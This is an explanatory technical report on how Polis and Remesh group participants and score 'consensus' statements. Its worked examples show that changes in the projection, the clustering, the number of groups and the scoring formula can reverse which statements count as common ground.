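# How far bridging results depend on how opinion groups are defined

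## How does Polis turn votes into groups and "consensus" statements?

Bridging is the approval of a statement by people who disagree on other matters. Online deliberation platforms are used to find bridging statements when hundreds or thousands of people discuss a contested question. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and software then gives each statement a bridging score, which measures how far approval of it extends across the participants' divides. The best-known platform is Polis, open-source software from 2012 that civic technologists in Taiwan used in 2015 to consult the public about Uber. Another is Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding. A few projects have since used such methods to choose principles for AI systems.

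Computing a bridging score requires some account of where the divides lie. Polis sorts all participants into non-overlapping groups, called a partition, and then measures approval within each group. But people can be grouped in many ways, and the list of "consensus" statements may depend on which grouping is used.

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used Remesh to ask members of the US public how AI assistants should behave. In one dialogue, 273 people considered what an assistant should do with requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus. Eleven of their answers had the same overall approval (the share of all voters who agree, ignoring groups) of 55%. To show the effect of grouping, this report counts an answer as common ground only if at least half of every group approves of it. Konya and colleagues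 ranked answers and did not use this cut-off.

Three of the eleven answers fail when the participants are split into three age groups, with 46% or 48% approval among the youngest. When the same people are split into religious and non-religious, those three pass but four others fail, with 48% or 49% approval among the non-religious. All eleven pass when the groups are men and women. Even two similar answers fail under different splits. One, which would give people all available information and refer them to the CDC, the US public health agency, fails only when the split is by age. The other, which would have the assistant rely heavily on sources like the CDC and the World Health Organization, fails only when the split is between religious and non-religious people.

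The margins are small. In the youngest group, which had 82 members, 46% is about three people short of half. A model also predicted many of the individual votes, because nobody can read every answer. These figures are therefore weak evidence about American opinion, but the votes were the same for every list.

Remesh grouped participants by what they reported about themselves. Polis forms opinion groups of people who voted alike, regardless of who they are, and this takes several more steps than using self-reports.

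### From votes to a map

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), all five of whom worked for the organisations behind the software, describe the full procedure in *Polis*. A moderator poses a question and usually adds a few "seed" statements. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time, and they can add their own. Each statement they add must be under 140 characters, according to *Participants*, a documentation page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis. Participants can't reply to statements, but they can vote against one they dislike or write a different one.

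The votes go into a vote matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. An agree is +1, a disagree is −1 and a pass is 0. Many cells stay blank, because few people vote on everything. Polis chooses each participant's next statement at random, but with unequal odds. Statements that attract agreement and few passes come up more often, as do statements that help to place people on the map described below. New statements get a boost as well: one factor in the formula starts at 9 for a statement without votes and sinks towards 1 as votes come in. Which cells get filled is therefore partly the software's doing. (The Uber consultation took place before Polis had this feature.)

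Polis leaves out participants who have cast too few votes to be placed, usually fewer than seven. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls seven a "magic number" and notes that the threshold is sometimes stricter.

The next step needs a complete table, so Polis fills each blank with the statement's average. If 60 people agree with a statement, 30 disagree and 10 pass, the average is (60 − 30) / 100 = +0.3, and everyone who never voted on it gets +0.3. A pass stays at 0. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, the computer scientist Davide Grossi (2026) objects on democratic grounds that filling a blank attributes to people an attitude they never expressed. Polis uses the filled-in values only to build the map, and the bridging score later counts real votes. Remesh, however, includes predicted votes in its approval rates.

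Polis then applies principal component analysis, or PCA, which replaces many columns of data with the few directions along which the rows differ most. In a conversation with only two statements, one could plot every participant on a sheet of paper, with agreement on one statement running to the right and agreement on the other running upward. With 98 statements there are 98 axes, too many to draw, but each participant is still a point in that space. PCA finds the line through the cloud of points along which they are most spread out. If people who like statement 3 also tend to like statement 17 and reject statement 40, the line will run in roughly that direction. PCA then finds the line at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread. A participant's positions along these two lines become their coordinates on a flat map. Mathematically, PCA picks the plane that minimises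 the sum of squared distances between the participants' points and their projections onto it.

Close to 2,000 people took part in the Uber consultation, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained. The first direction captured 22% of the variance (the total spread in the votes) and separated supporters of Uber from opponents. The second captured 6.2% and seemed to follow attitudes to regulation. Polis forms its groups only from the map of these two directions, which held a little over a quarter of the variance.

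Polis also adjusts for participants who cast few votes. Their rows are mostly averages, so they land near the middle of the map whatever they think. To correct for this, Polis multiplies a participant's coordinates by √(C / Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves to twice their original distance from the centre. Small and colleagues added the square root after tests in which C / Cₚ alone pushed people out too far. They call the whole correction "somewhat ad hoc".

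### From the map to groups

Polis divides the map into groups using k-means, a clustering method that splits points into k groups so that each point lies close to its group's average. The method starts with k provisional centres. Each point joins the nearest centre, each centre moves to the average position of its points, and the two steps repeat until no point changes group. This procedure aims to minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their centres.

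Polis runs k-means twice. The first run makes up to 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data that the live map has to load whenever new votes arrive. The second run combines these clusters into two to five groups. K-means cannot choose the number of groups, k, which has to be set before it starts. It also returns clusters even when the data has no structure, according to a course page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne.

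Polis settles the number with the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own group than to the next nearest one. For a single point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its group and *b* its average distance to the points of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A point with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 3/4. A point halfway between two groups scores about 0, and a point closer to another group than to its own scores below 0. The average over all points is the score for the whole division, and Polis selects the k with the highest score. Early in a conversation the best k can flip back and forth as votes arrive, so Polis switches to a new k only after it has scored highest four times in a row.

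In the Uber case, Polis sorted participants into two groups without interpreting what either one stood for. To help people interpret the groups, it lists the statements that set each one apart. It finds these by dividing the rate at which a group's members cast a given vote by the rate at which everyone else does. One group's statements were about public safety and unfair competition with taxis, while the other's were about Uber's better service and safer drivers. Human readers later labelled the groups "anti-Uber" and "pro-Uber".

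### From groups to a consensus score

With the groups in place, Polis scores each statement by what it calls group-informed consensus (or group-aware consensus). For each group it estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2).

Polis then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted and keep a few votes from producing extreme values. For example, if two people in a group have voted and both agree, the estimate is 3/4 rather than 1.

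Take an invented statement and two groups:

| | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Votes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 79 | 12 | 7 | 98 | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Group B | 29 | 9 | 10 | 48 | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |

The group-informed consensus is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Overall approval is 108 out of 146, or 74%.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* defines the denominator as everyone in the group who votes on the statement, including those who pass, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. This is a little odd, because the map places a pass midway between agreeing and disagreeing. The score also depends on whether an unsure person presses "pass" or never votes on the statement. If the ten people in group B who passed had not voted, that group's estimate would be 30 / 40 = 0.75 and the statement's score would be 0.60.

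In a GitHub discussion of the Polis code, a user proposed that a pass should weigh less, perhaps half as much as a disagreement. If each pass in group B added only half a vote to the denominator, the group's estimate would be 30 / 45, or 0.67. Someone replied that the question was open to philosophical debate, but preferred to leave such variants to custom analyses because users might otherwise lose track of which version of the score they were reading.

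Multiplying the groups' estimates lets a small group lower the score sharply. If the example gains a third group of ten people who all disagree, that group's estimate is 1/12, and the score drops from 0.48 to 0.04, while overall approval only falls from 74% to 69%. This is deliberate. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the score as a guard against the tyranny of the majority, in which a couple of large groups would get their way, and explains that one small group united against a statement can prevent it from scoring high.

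The Polis report lets users sort statements by the score, and the "consensus" statements are those near the top, though the formula sets no cutoff. In the Uber conversation, statements with broad support included calls for passenger liability insurance and for fair regulation of the whole transport business. Support depended a good deal on wording. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi service could improve.

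### Groups fixed in advance

Remesh differs from Polis in where its groups come from and how it combines them. The organisers decide beforehand which groups count. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which the platform computed each demographic segment's agreement with every statement. Konya and colleagues used age, gender, religion, race and political party. These groups overlap, since everyone has both an age and a religion. Only four of the eleven answers about vaccine information had more than 50% agreement in every age, religious and gender group.

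Konya and colleagues scored statements by minimum-group approval, which is the approval rate in the group that likes the statement least. They call it max-min bridging agreement. If the organisers had named groups A and B in advance, the statement in the table above would have an approval rate of 79 / 98 = 81% in group A and 29 / 48 = 60% in group B, so its minimum-group approval would be 60%. A change in group A's approval would not affect this figure as long as group A remained the more favourable group. Under the product, however, raising group A's estimate from 0.80 to 0.95 would raise the statement's score from 0.48 to 0.57.

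Using the product instead of the minimum can change which statements rank as the best bridges, even when the groups are the same. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, and a statement that 60 of them approve. If 60% of each group approves, the minimum is 0.60 and the product of the raw approval rates is 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group and 30 of the 70 in the large one approve, both scores are 0.43. The lopsided split therefore scores higher than the even one on the product but lower on the minimum. Blair and colleagues explain that the product increases with the number of pairs of approvers who come from different groups, and that this number is highest when each group contributes the same number of approvers, whatever its size.

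Where the groups come from and which score to use are separate decisions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts Remesh's predefined groups with those that Polis and Community Notes (X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system) learn from the data. But Konya and colleagues note that one could just as well take the minimum over groups that emerge from voting, or use Polis's product instead.

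### What could have been done otherwise

Which statements appear near the top of a Polis report depends on at least seven choices that reasonable analysts could make differently.

| Choice | What Polis does | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | Fills in the statement's average | Predict each missing vote with a model |
| Dimensions | Keeps two, found by PCA | Keep more, or use another projection |
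| Clustering method | k-means | Look for communities in a network of participants |
| Number of groups | 2 to 5, by silhouette score | Let the analyst set it |
| Participants | Usually those with at least seven votes | Raise or lower the minimum |
| Statements | Those that moderators leave in | Moderate more lightly or more strictly |
| Score | Product of estimated agreement rates | Minimum-group approval |

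The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* states that there is no one "right way" to detect the groups. It defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, but acknowledges that the method can find only a limited range of patterns. The project also lists tools for further analysis, including UMAP, which projects data nonlinearly, unlike PCA, and Leiden, which searches a network for communities. Polis Community's *API Reference* documents a library that imitates the Polis procedure and lets users change both the projection method and how k-means picks its starting centres. Some options draw the centres at random, while the one named after Polis takes the first distinct points in the data.

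Grossi is more concerned with whether the standard methods suit the purpose. PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data, and k-means can put a person in a group whose centre is far from their position, because it minimises the total squared distance across all participants. Grossi suggests that these steps should also optimise for fairness to participants, and points to existing work on fair clustering.

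The score also has more than two versions. Konya and colleagues concede that minimum-group approval ignores group size and depends entirely on the least favourable group. They propose a weighted average of the groups' approval rates, with one adjustable parameter for how heavily the least favourable groups count and another for how much size matters. At one setting the formula gives overall approval, and at another, minimum-group approval. They consider the right setting an open question and say it may vary with the situation.

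Researchers can also use the groups outside the conversation that produced them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), a study of vague wording, takes the two groups that Polis finds in its datasets and measures bridging by the agreement rates in each. Any such measure depends on how Polis divided the participants as well as how they voted. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in the Polis documentation that group-informed consensus "can vary significantly based on what the chosen opinion groups look like".

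## When can a different grouping change the verdict on a statement?

Regrouping participants doesn't change their votes, so a statement's overall approval stays the same, which limits how far its bridging score can move. These limits are easiest to derive if everyone has voted on every statement and the approval rates are raw, without the 1 that Polis adds to the number of agree votes and the 2 it adds to the total number of votes.

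### Overall approval is a ceiling

Take 1,000 people in a group of 700 and a group of 300. In the large group 560 people approve of a statement, or 80%, and in the small one 120 do, or 40%. Overall approval is 680 out of 1,000, which is also the average of the two rates weighted by group size:

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%.

The same holds for any number of groups. Overall approval is an average of the groups' approval rates, so it is never lower than minimum-group approval. The two are equal only when every group approves at the same rate, because if one group is above the average, another must be below it. Blair and colleagues prove this as half of a theorem on what maximises each score.

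The product of the groups' approval rates is at most the minimum, because it equals the smallest rate multiplied by the others, none of which is above 1. The minimum, in turn, is at most overall approval. So if a statement needs 60% approval in every group, one with 59% overall fails under any grouping.

With two groups one can also work out exactly how far below the ceiling the minimum falls:

minimum = overall approval − (share of the more favourable group × gap between the groups).

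In the example, the minimum is 68% − (0.7 × 40 points) = 40%. Only the part in brackets depends on the grouping. Konya and colleagues say that choosing answers by their minimum roughly means choosing those with high overall agreement and low polarisation, which they define as the difference between the highest and lowest group. Under the formula, a given gap also lowers the minimum more when the unfavourable group is small. A gap of 40 points lowers it by 20 points if the groups are equal in size, and by 36 if the unfavourable group is a tenth of the participants.

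### Splitting a group can only make the test harder

If the group of 300 is split into 200 people, of whom 100 approve, and 100 people, of whom 20 approve, the minimum approval rate falls from 40% to 20%. The product of the approval rates falls from 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08.

Neither score could have risen. The old rate of 40% is an average of the new rates, so at least one new rate is no higher than 40%, and the minimum can't go up. In the product score, two new factors replace one old factor. Their product is no larger than the smaller of the two, which is no larger than the old factor.

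Each time a group is split, the standard moves some way from majority support towards unanimity. At one extreme, everyone is in one group, both scores equal overall approval, and a threshold of just over 50% amounts to majority rule. At the other, each participant is in a separate group, and both scores are 1 if everyone approves of the statement and 0 if a single person objects.

Dividing people into smaller groups can quickly change the verdict on a statement. Konya and colleagues checked support for their final policies in 19 demographic segments: five by age, two by gender, and three each by religion, race, education and political party. Because these segments treat age, religion and gender separately, they could miss what young non-religious women think, for example. But crossing all six divisions gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 810 cells, and about 1,000 people took part in each final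 vote. With little more than one person per cell on average, almost any dissent would bring the lowest support in any cell to zero. Konya and colleagues instead drew their segments so that each had at least 100 people.

The minimum and the product part ways when a split divides people who think alike. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and two statements:

| | Approval in A | Approval in B | Minimum | Product |
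|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 0.54 |
| Statement 2 | 80% | 65% | 65% | 0.52 |

Splitting group A into two halves that approve at the same rates as before leaves both minimums unchanged. The products become 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.32 for statement 1 and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.42 for statement 2, so statement 2 now leads. This happens because group A contributes two factors instead of one, not because the split uncovered hidden disagreement.

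Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus*, a documentation page for a platform similar to Polis, explains that groups get equal weight regardless of size so that smaller groups are heard. That is a fair reason not to weight groups by size, but equal weighting also means that people with similar opinions gain weight whenever the software happens to split them into two groups.

This applies only when the new groups fit inside the old ones. When k-means goes from two groups to three, it usually redraws the boundaries instead of just splitting one group, so a score can rise. Suppose 90% of city dwellers and 50% of an equal number of country dwellers approve of a statement. If those are the two groups, the statement's minimum approval is 50%. If there are instead three groups, each with as many city as country dwellers approving at those same rates, the minimum is 70%.

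### When a verdict is safe

Overall approval also limits how low approval can fall within any one group, provided that no group is too small. If 90% of 1,000 people approve of a statement, 100 do not. Even if a grouping puts all 100 in the same group of 200, approval in that group is still 50%.

In general, let overall approval be *a* and let every group hold at least a share *w* of the participants. Dissenters make up 1 − *a* of everyone. Even if they all land in the smallest permitted group, they are at most (1 − *a*) / *w* of it. So no group's approval is below

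1 − (1 − *a*) / *w*.

If there are at least as many dissenters as people in the smallest permitted group, a group could consist entirely of dissenters. The formula then gives zero or less, so there is no floor.

A statement is certain to pass a threshold *t* in every group when this floor is at or above *t*. Rearranged, that means an overall approval of at least 1 − *w*(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 60% and groups of at least 20%, it comes to 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92%. There are then three cases:

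- Below 60% overall, a statement never passes.
- At 92% or above, it always passes.
- In between, it passes under some groupings and fails under others.

The verdict can go either way at any level of overall approval within the middle case. If 70% of 1,000 people approve of a statement, there are 300 dissenters. If they are spread evenly, every group approves at 70%, but if 200 of them form a group of their own, approval in that group is zero. Even at 91% overall approval, placing all 90 dissenters in a group of 200 brings that group's approval down to 55%.

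Real opinion groups are often unequal in size, which widens the range. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* lists the sizes of the two groups that Polis found in each of four conversations, estimated from the largest number of votes each group cast on any one statement. One conversation is the Uber consultation, and the other three are from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate policy. The last column applies the formula using the size of the smaller group in each conversation as the minimum group size.

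| Conversation | Group sizes | Smaller group's share | Overall approval that guarantees 60% in every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 410 and 398 | 49% | 80% |
| Production and consumption | 540 and 134 | 20% | 92% |
| Housing | 705 and 335 | 32% | 87% |
| Energy | 984 and 206 | 17% | 93% |

In the energy conversation, then, a statement with 90% approval could still fail.

Missing votes can make the guarantee harder to reach. The floor and the ceiling still hold for any one statement if one counts only the people who voted on it and uses the group's share of those voters. A group with 20% of the participants may supply only 5% of the votes on a statement added late, and the guarantee then starts at 98% instead of 92%.

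With smoothing, splitting a small group can slightly raise the minimum estimated approval, which can't happen with raw percentages. If ten people all disagree, Polis's formula estimates their approval at 1/12, or 8%. If they are split into two groups of five, the estimate for each group is 1/7, or 14%. The effect shrinks as votes accumulate.

### How much of the range do real groupings use?

The floor describes the worst case, in which a statement's dissenters all end up together. Approval in randomly drawn groups would be far above it. If 70% of 1,000 people approve of a statement, approval in a random group of 200 would usually be within about six points of 70%. A group's approval comes close to the floor only when dissenters are concentrated in that group. This is more likely with opinion groups than with random ones, because the clustering uses the votes themselves, including those on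 the statement in question.

Requiring support across demographic groups can be a much milder test. The table gives the lowest support that Konya and colleagues found within each of their six divisions, for three sets of guidelines on how AI assistants should behave.

| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall support | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Lowest by age | 72% | 78% | 73% |
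| Lowest by gender | 70% | 79% | 75% |
| Lowest by religion | 70% | 75% | 76% |
| Lowest by race | 70% | 79% | 74% |
| Lowest by education | 70% | 79% | 76% |
| Lowest by political party | 72% | 77% | 72% |

The minimums could mathematically have been much lower. Everyone in the youngest age segment, about 11% of the participants, could have dissented, which would have put the minimum by age at zero. Men and women each made up about half, so the minimum by gender could have fallen only to between 48% and 60%, depending on the policy. The actual minimums are all two to six points below overall support, so Americans of different ages, religions and parties mostly agreed on these questions.

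Small differences still decide the outcome when the threshold is close to overall support. If a policy needed 75% support in every group, the wars and conflicts policy would pass under all six divisions and the medical advice policy would fail under all six. The vaccine policy would pass with people grouped by gender, religion or education, but fail with them grouped by age, race or party. It would also rank above the wars and conflicts policy with people grouped by religion, and below it under the other five divisions.

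That is weak evidence about public opinion, because each policy went to a separate sample and the standard error in a segment of 100 people is about four points. But a facilitator who has to apply a threshold gets only one sample, and couldn't tell whether the reluctance found under a particular division was real or just noise.

### Two statements can change places

Those policies differed in overall support, so this hypothetical example shows a reversal caused by the grouping alone. A population consists of four equal sets of people: young urban, old urban, young rural and old rural. Statement X, perhaps about bus lanes, has 90% approval among urban people and 50% among rural people, regardless of age. Statement Y, perhaps about student debt, has 90% approval among the young and 50% among the old, regardless of where they live.

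| | Urban young | Urban old | Rural young | Rural old | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Y | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |

If the groups are young and old, each contains as many urban as rural people, so X gets (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70% in both. Y gets 90% in one and 50% in the other. If the groups are urban and rural, X gets 90% in one and 50% in the other, while Y gets 70% in both.

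| Groups | Minimum for X | Minimum for Y | Product for X | Product for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, old | 70% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Urban, rural | 50% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| All four sets | 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On both scores, X leads when the groups are defined by age and Y leads when they are defined by place. With a threshold of 60% in every group, only X counts as common ground under the age grouping, and only Y does under the place grouping. When all four sets are used, the two statements tie and neither meets the threshold.

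On Remesh, the organisers would choose whether to group people by age or by place, and could defend either choice. On Polis, the groups would depend on how people voted on the other statements. If most of those statements divide town from country, the opinion groups will tend to do so as well, and Y will rank above X. If people had spent the same week arguing about pensions, the groups might have divided by age instead, with X ranking above Y.

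If everyone who approves of Y also approves of X, no regrouping can put Y ahead, because X does at least as well as Y in every possible group. Without a limit on group size, this is nearly the only safe case. If even one person approves of Y but not of X, a grouping can place that person alone in one group and everyone else in another. X then has a minimum and a product of zero, while Y scores above zero on both as long as somebody else approves of it.

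Setting a minimum group size rules out groups of one person and limits how much regrouping can change the ranking. If every group must contain at least 20% of participants, a statement with 95% approval overall has at least 75% approval in every group. When statements are ranked by their lowest approval in any group, no statement with less than 75% approval overall can rank above it. At 90% approval overall, the guaranteed minimum is only 50%, so a statement with 60% approval spread evenly across the groups can rank higher, even though its overall approval is 30 points lower.

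### A product means little without the number of groups

Thresholds on the product are also a problem because the product shrinks as groups are added, even if they all agree. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, Gelauff (2026) lists Polis's limit of two to five groups as one of the developer's choices that restrict the results. Even within that range, the meaning of a score changes considerably with the number of groups.

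| Number of groups | Product if every group approves at 80% | Approval needed in every group for a product of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 87% |

A statement with 80% support in every group would pass a threshold of 0.5 in a conversation with two groups but miss it by a wide margin in one with five. Polis sets no threshold, and within one conversation it scores every statement on the same number of groups at any given time. The problem arises when someone applies one threshold to several conversations, or keeps the same threshold while the software changes the number of groups.

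An obvious fix is to take the square root of the product for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on. That gives 80% in every row of the table, but it breaks the rule that splitting a group never raises a statement's score. With groups at 90% and 40%, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.60. Splitting the favourable group into two identical halves raises the score to the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.69, because the statement's supporters now count as two groups.

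The minimum approval rate across groups has neither problem. If every group has 80% approval, the minimum is 80% however many groups there are, and splitting a group into subgroups with the same approval rate doesn't change it. A threshold on the minimum can still become harder to meet as the number of groups grows, but only if the new groups differ in their approval rates.

### Separating the formula from the groups

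Two platforms or analysts may disagree about which statements are common ground because they define the groups differently, use different formulas, or both. Applying both formulas to the same groups isolates the effect of the formula.

With two groups of equal size, overall approval *a* and a gap *g* between them, the rates are *a* + *g*/2 and *a* − *g*/2. The scores are then

minimum = *a* − *g*/2,

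product = *a*² − (*g*/2)².

For a given overall approval, a 10-point gap between two equal groups lowers the minimum by five points but the product by only 0.0025. Even the 40-point gap in the example of X and Y lowered the product by just 0.04. So with equal groups, ranking by the product is close to ranking by overall approval unless the gaps are large. For example, a statement with 87% and 57% approval has a higher product (0.496) than one with 70% in both groups (0.49), although its minimum is 13 points lower.

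When groups differ in size, the choice of formula can also change which statement scores higher. Blair and colleagues give an example with groups of 70 and 30 people, in which one statement is approved by 30 people from each group and another has the same number of approvers spread in proportion to group size. The first scores higher on the product of the two groups' approval rates (0.43 to 0.36) but lower on the minimum rate.

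Their second example keeps thirty approvers in each group but changes the group sizes. This amounts to moving 20 disapprovers from the group of 70 to the group of 30, so that both have 50 members. The statement then looks worse on the product, which falls from (30 × 30) / (70 × 30) = 0.43 to (30 × 30) / (50 × 50) = 0.36, but better on the minimum, which rises from 43% to 60%.

Blair and colleagues suggest that if approval counts for more when it comes from varied people, disapproval may need to as well. In that case, the score should fall when the dissenters no longer all belong to one group. They also cite the opposing view, from work on veto power, that a large, like-minded group of dissatisfied people should be able to block a proposal. They leave the dispute open and propose an alternative score that ignores how the disapprovers are distributed.

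*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* offers some evidence on how often the choice of formula matters in practice. It reports that the minimum "closely tracks" the product in the four conversations in the table of group sizes above, with Polis's two groups held fixed, but it gives no coefficient. In two of the four conversations, one group is about four times as large as the other, so the agreement isn't just a result of equal group sizes.

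Part of this finding follows from the arithmetic, however. If the less favourable of two groups approves at 60%, the other approves at between 60% and 100%, so the product of the two rates is between 0.36 and 0.60. With five groups and the same minimum, the product can be between 0.08 and 0.60. The finding is reassuring for conversations with two groups but provides little evidence about those with four or five.

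The reverse test keeps the formula fixed and changes the groups. Blair and colleagues ran such a test by accident while checking their own version of Polis's score on a conversation with 371 statements. Their scores matched the official ones almost exactly when they used Polis's groups, but one statement's score was off by 0.565, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they used groups from their own imitation of the Polis method.

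## How much do the projection and the clustering method matter?

Blair and colleagues rescored a conversation from Bowling Green 2050, a planning exercise in Kentucky. Their scores matched the official ones only when they kept Polis's groups. When they used groups from a fresh run of k-means, the statements ranked differently, with a Spearman correlation of 0.926 and a Kendall correlation of 0.773 between the new ranking and the official one. On both measures, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

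Two rankings with correlations this high can still differ considerably. Spearman's measure correlates the statements' positions in the two lists. With 371 statements, a value of 0.926 corresponds to a typical shift of about 41 places (the root mean square, ignoring ties). Kendall's measure is the share of statement pairs in the same order in both lists minus the share in opposite order. At 0.773, about 11% of pairs have switched order, or roughly 7,800 out of 68,635.

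Neither measure is very informative about the top ten, which is the part people read. Swapping the entire top ten with the ten statements below it would reverse only 100 pairs and leave a Kendall correlation of 0.997. All ten could also keep their places while the rest of the list is reshuffled. As a rough guide, if the two sets of scores were jointly normal, six or seven of the original top ten would remain there at correlations of this size.

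The largest change in any one score, 0.565, is too big to come only from a change in the number of groups. If every group approves of a statement at the same rate, going from two groups to five lowers the product by at most 0.33. So in at least one of the two groupings, some group must have approved of this statement much less than the others did, or cast very few votes on it.

This comparison covers only one conversation and one fresh run. Blair and colleagues attribute the gap to the way Polis starts each clustering from the previous result. But in describing their own procedure, they don't mention Polis's correction for participants with few votes or its preliminary run that makes up to 100 small clusters, so some of the gap may come from those differences.

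### What the map loses

When Polis fills a blank with the statement's average, that cell does not move the participant away from the centre of the map. Someone who has voted on a random tenth of the statements therefore lands, on average, a tenth as far out as they would with a full set of votes. The correction multiplies this distance by √10, which brings them to about a third of the full distance. In general, someone who votes on a share *f* of the statements lands at √*f* of the full distance. Gelauff found that the median participant in open-ended conversations voted on 15% of the available statements, which would put them at 39%. People with firm views and few votes can therefore end up near the boundary between groups, where one more vote may change which group they are assigned to.

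The correction can also overshoot. Polis favours statements that help place people on the map, so a participant's early votes reveal more about their position than votes on randomly chosen statements would. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the assumption behind the correction. They also report a bug that treated statements removed by moderators as if every participant had voted on them. Suppose moderators remove 150 of 200 statements and someone votes on 10 of the remaining 50. That person's distance from the centre should grow by a factor of √(50 / 10) ≈ 2.2, but with the bug it grows by only √(200 / 160) ≈ 1.1. Heavy moderation could therefore change people's positions, and possibly their groups, even if no votes on the remaining statements changed.

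Reducing the map to two dimensions discards any divide that comes third or later. What decides the order is variance, which depends on how many statements concern a divide and how evenly it splits people. With votes coded as +1 and −1, a statement that a share *p* of people approve has a variance of 4*p*(1 − *p*). If several statements split people in exactly the same way, their variances add up along one direction. Here is an invented conversation with three unrelated divides:

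| Divide | Statements | Split | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road pricing | 20 | 50–50 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| Housing | 15 | 50–50 | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| Disability access | 25 | 90–10 | 25 × 0.36 = 9 |

PCA keeps road pricing and housing but drops disability access from the map, even though more statements are about disability access than about either of the others. The 10% minority is then scattered across the groups that k-means forms. If everyone in that minority rejects a statement and 90% of everyone else approves of it, approval is about 81% in every group. If the minority had formed its own group, approval there would have been zero. Polis's score therefore protects a small, united group only if that group is visible on the map.

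In the Uber conversation, the map left out about 72% of the variance. Much of that was probably individual variation, which exists in any set of votes, but the map alone doesn't show how much of the missing variance came from further divides.

Grossi objects that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data. In such data, two statements can measure the same attitude and still be only weakly correlated. Suppose ten people differ only in how strict they want speed limits to be. Nine approve of a mild statement, and only the strictest person approves of an extreme one. The correlation between the two statements is only 0.11, because one is popular and the other is not. PCA treats weakly correlated statements as largely separate dimensions, so a single scale from mild to strict can appear as a curve across two dimensions, which statisticians call the horseshoe effect. That one divide can then take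 up both dimensions of a two-dimensional opinion map.

PCA also gives the most weight to statements that split people evenly, which may rank some good bridges too low. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis procedure to 2,836 approval ballots from the 2007 French presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval, spread evenly along the main political axis. He came first on two scores that average over many ways of splitting the voters, but 11th out of 12 under the Polis procedure. Neither missing votes nor a warm start can explain the low rank, because every voter had judged every candidate and Blair and colleagues clustered the voters only once.

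They attribute this result to the particular clustering but don't explain how it arose. One plausible explanation is that Bayrou's approvals, at 47%, have nearly the highest possible variance, more than eight times that of a candidate with 3% approval. The map would then tend to separate people who approved of Bayrou from people who didn't, and a group with few Bayrou supporters would lower his product.

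Grossi also questions whether minimising total squared distance, as PCA does, can be justified in a democratic process. He calls for "fair dimensionality reduction", a projection that loses little information but also guarantees fair representation of participants' attitudes. He leaves the exact meaning of fairness to further research. One option would be to require that the projection distort all groups' positions to a similar degree. But someone would then have to define the groups before making the projection, which is supposed to help find them.

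### Drawing lines through an even spread

Suppose participants are spread evenly over a square map, and approval of a statement rises steadily from 40% at the left edge to 100% at the right. If k-means is set to form two groups, a vertical cut and a horizontal cut fit the data equally well.

| Cut | Approval in each group | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 55% and 85% | 55% | 0.47 |
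| Horizontal | 70% and 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

With a threshold of 60% in every group, the statement fails under the vertical cut and passes under the horizontal one. Both cuts fit the opinions equally well, so which one k-means produces depends on where it places its provisional centres. Under either cut, two people just across the line from each other are in different groups even though they agree on almost everything.

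The silhouette score can be high even when there are no distinct groups. If people are spread evenly along a line and k-means cuts it in half, the average silhouette is 0.63, which is high enough to suggest real structure by the standards in many textbooks.

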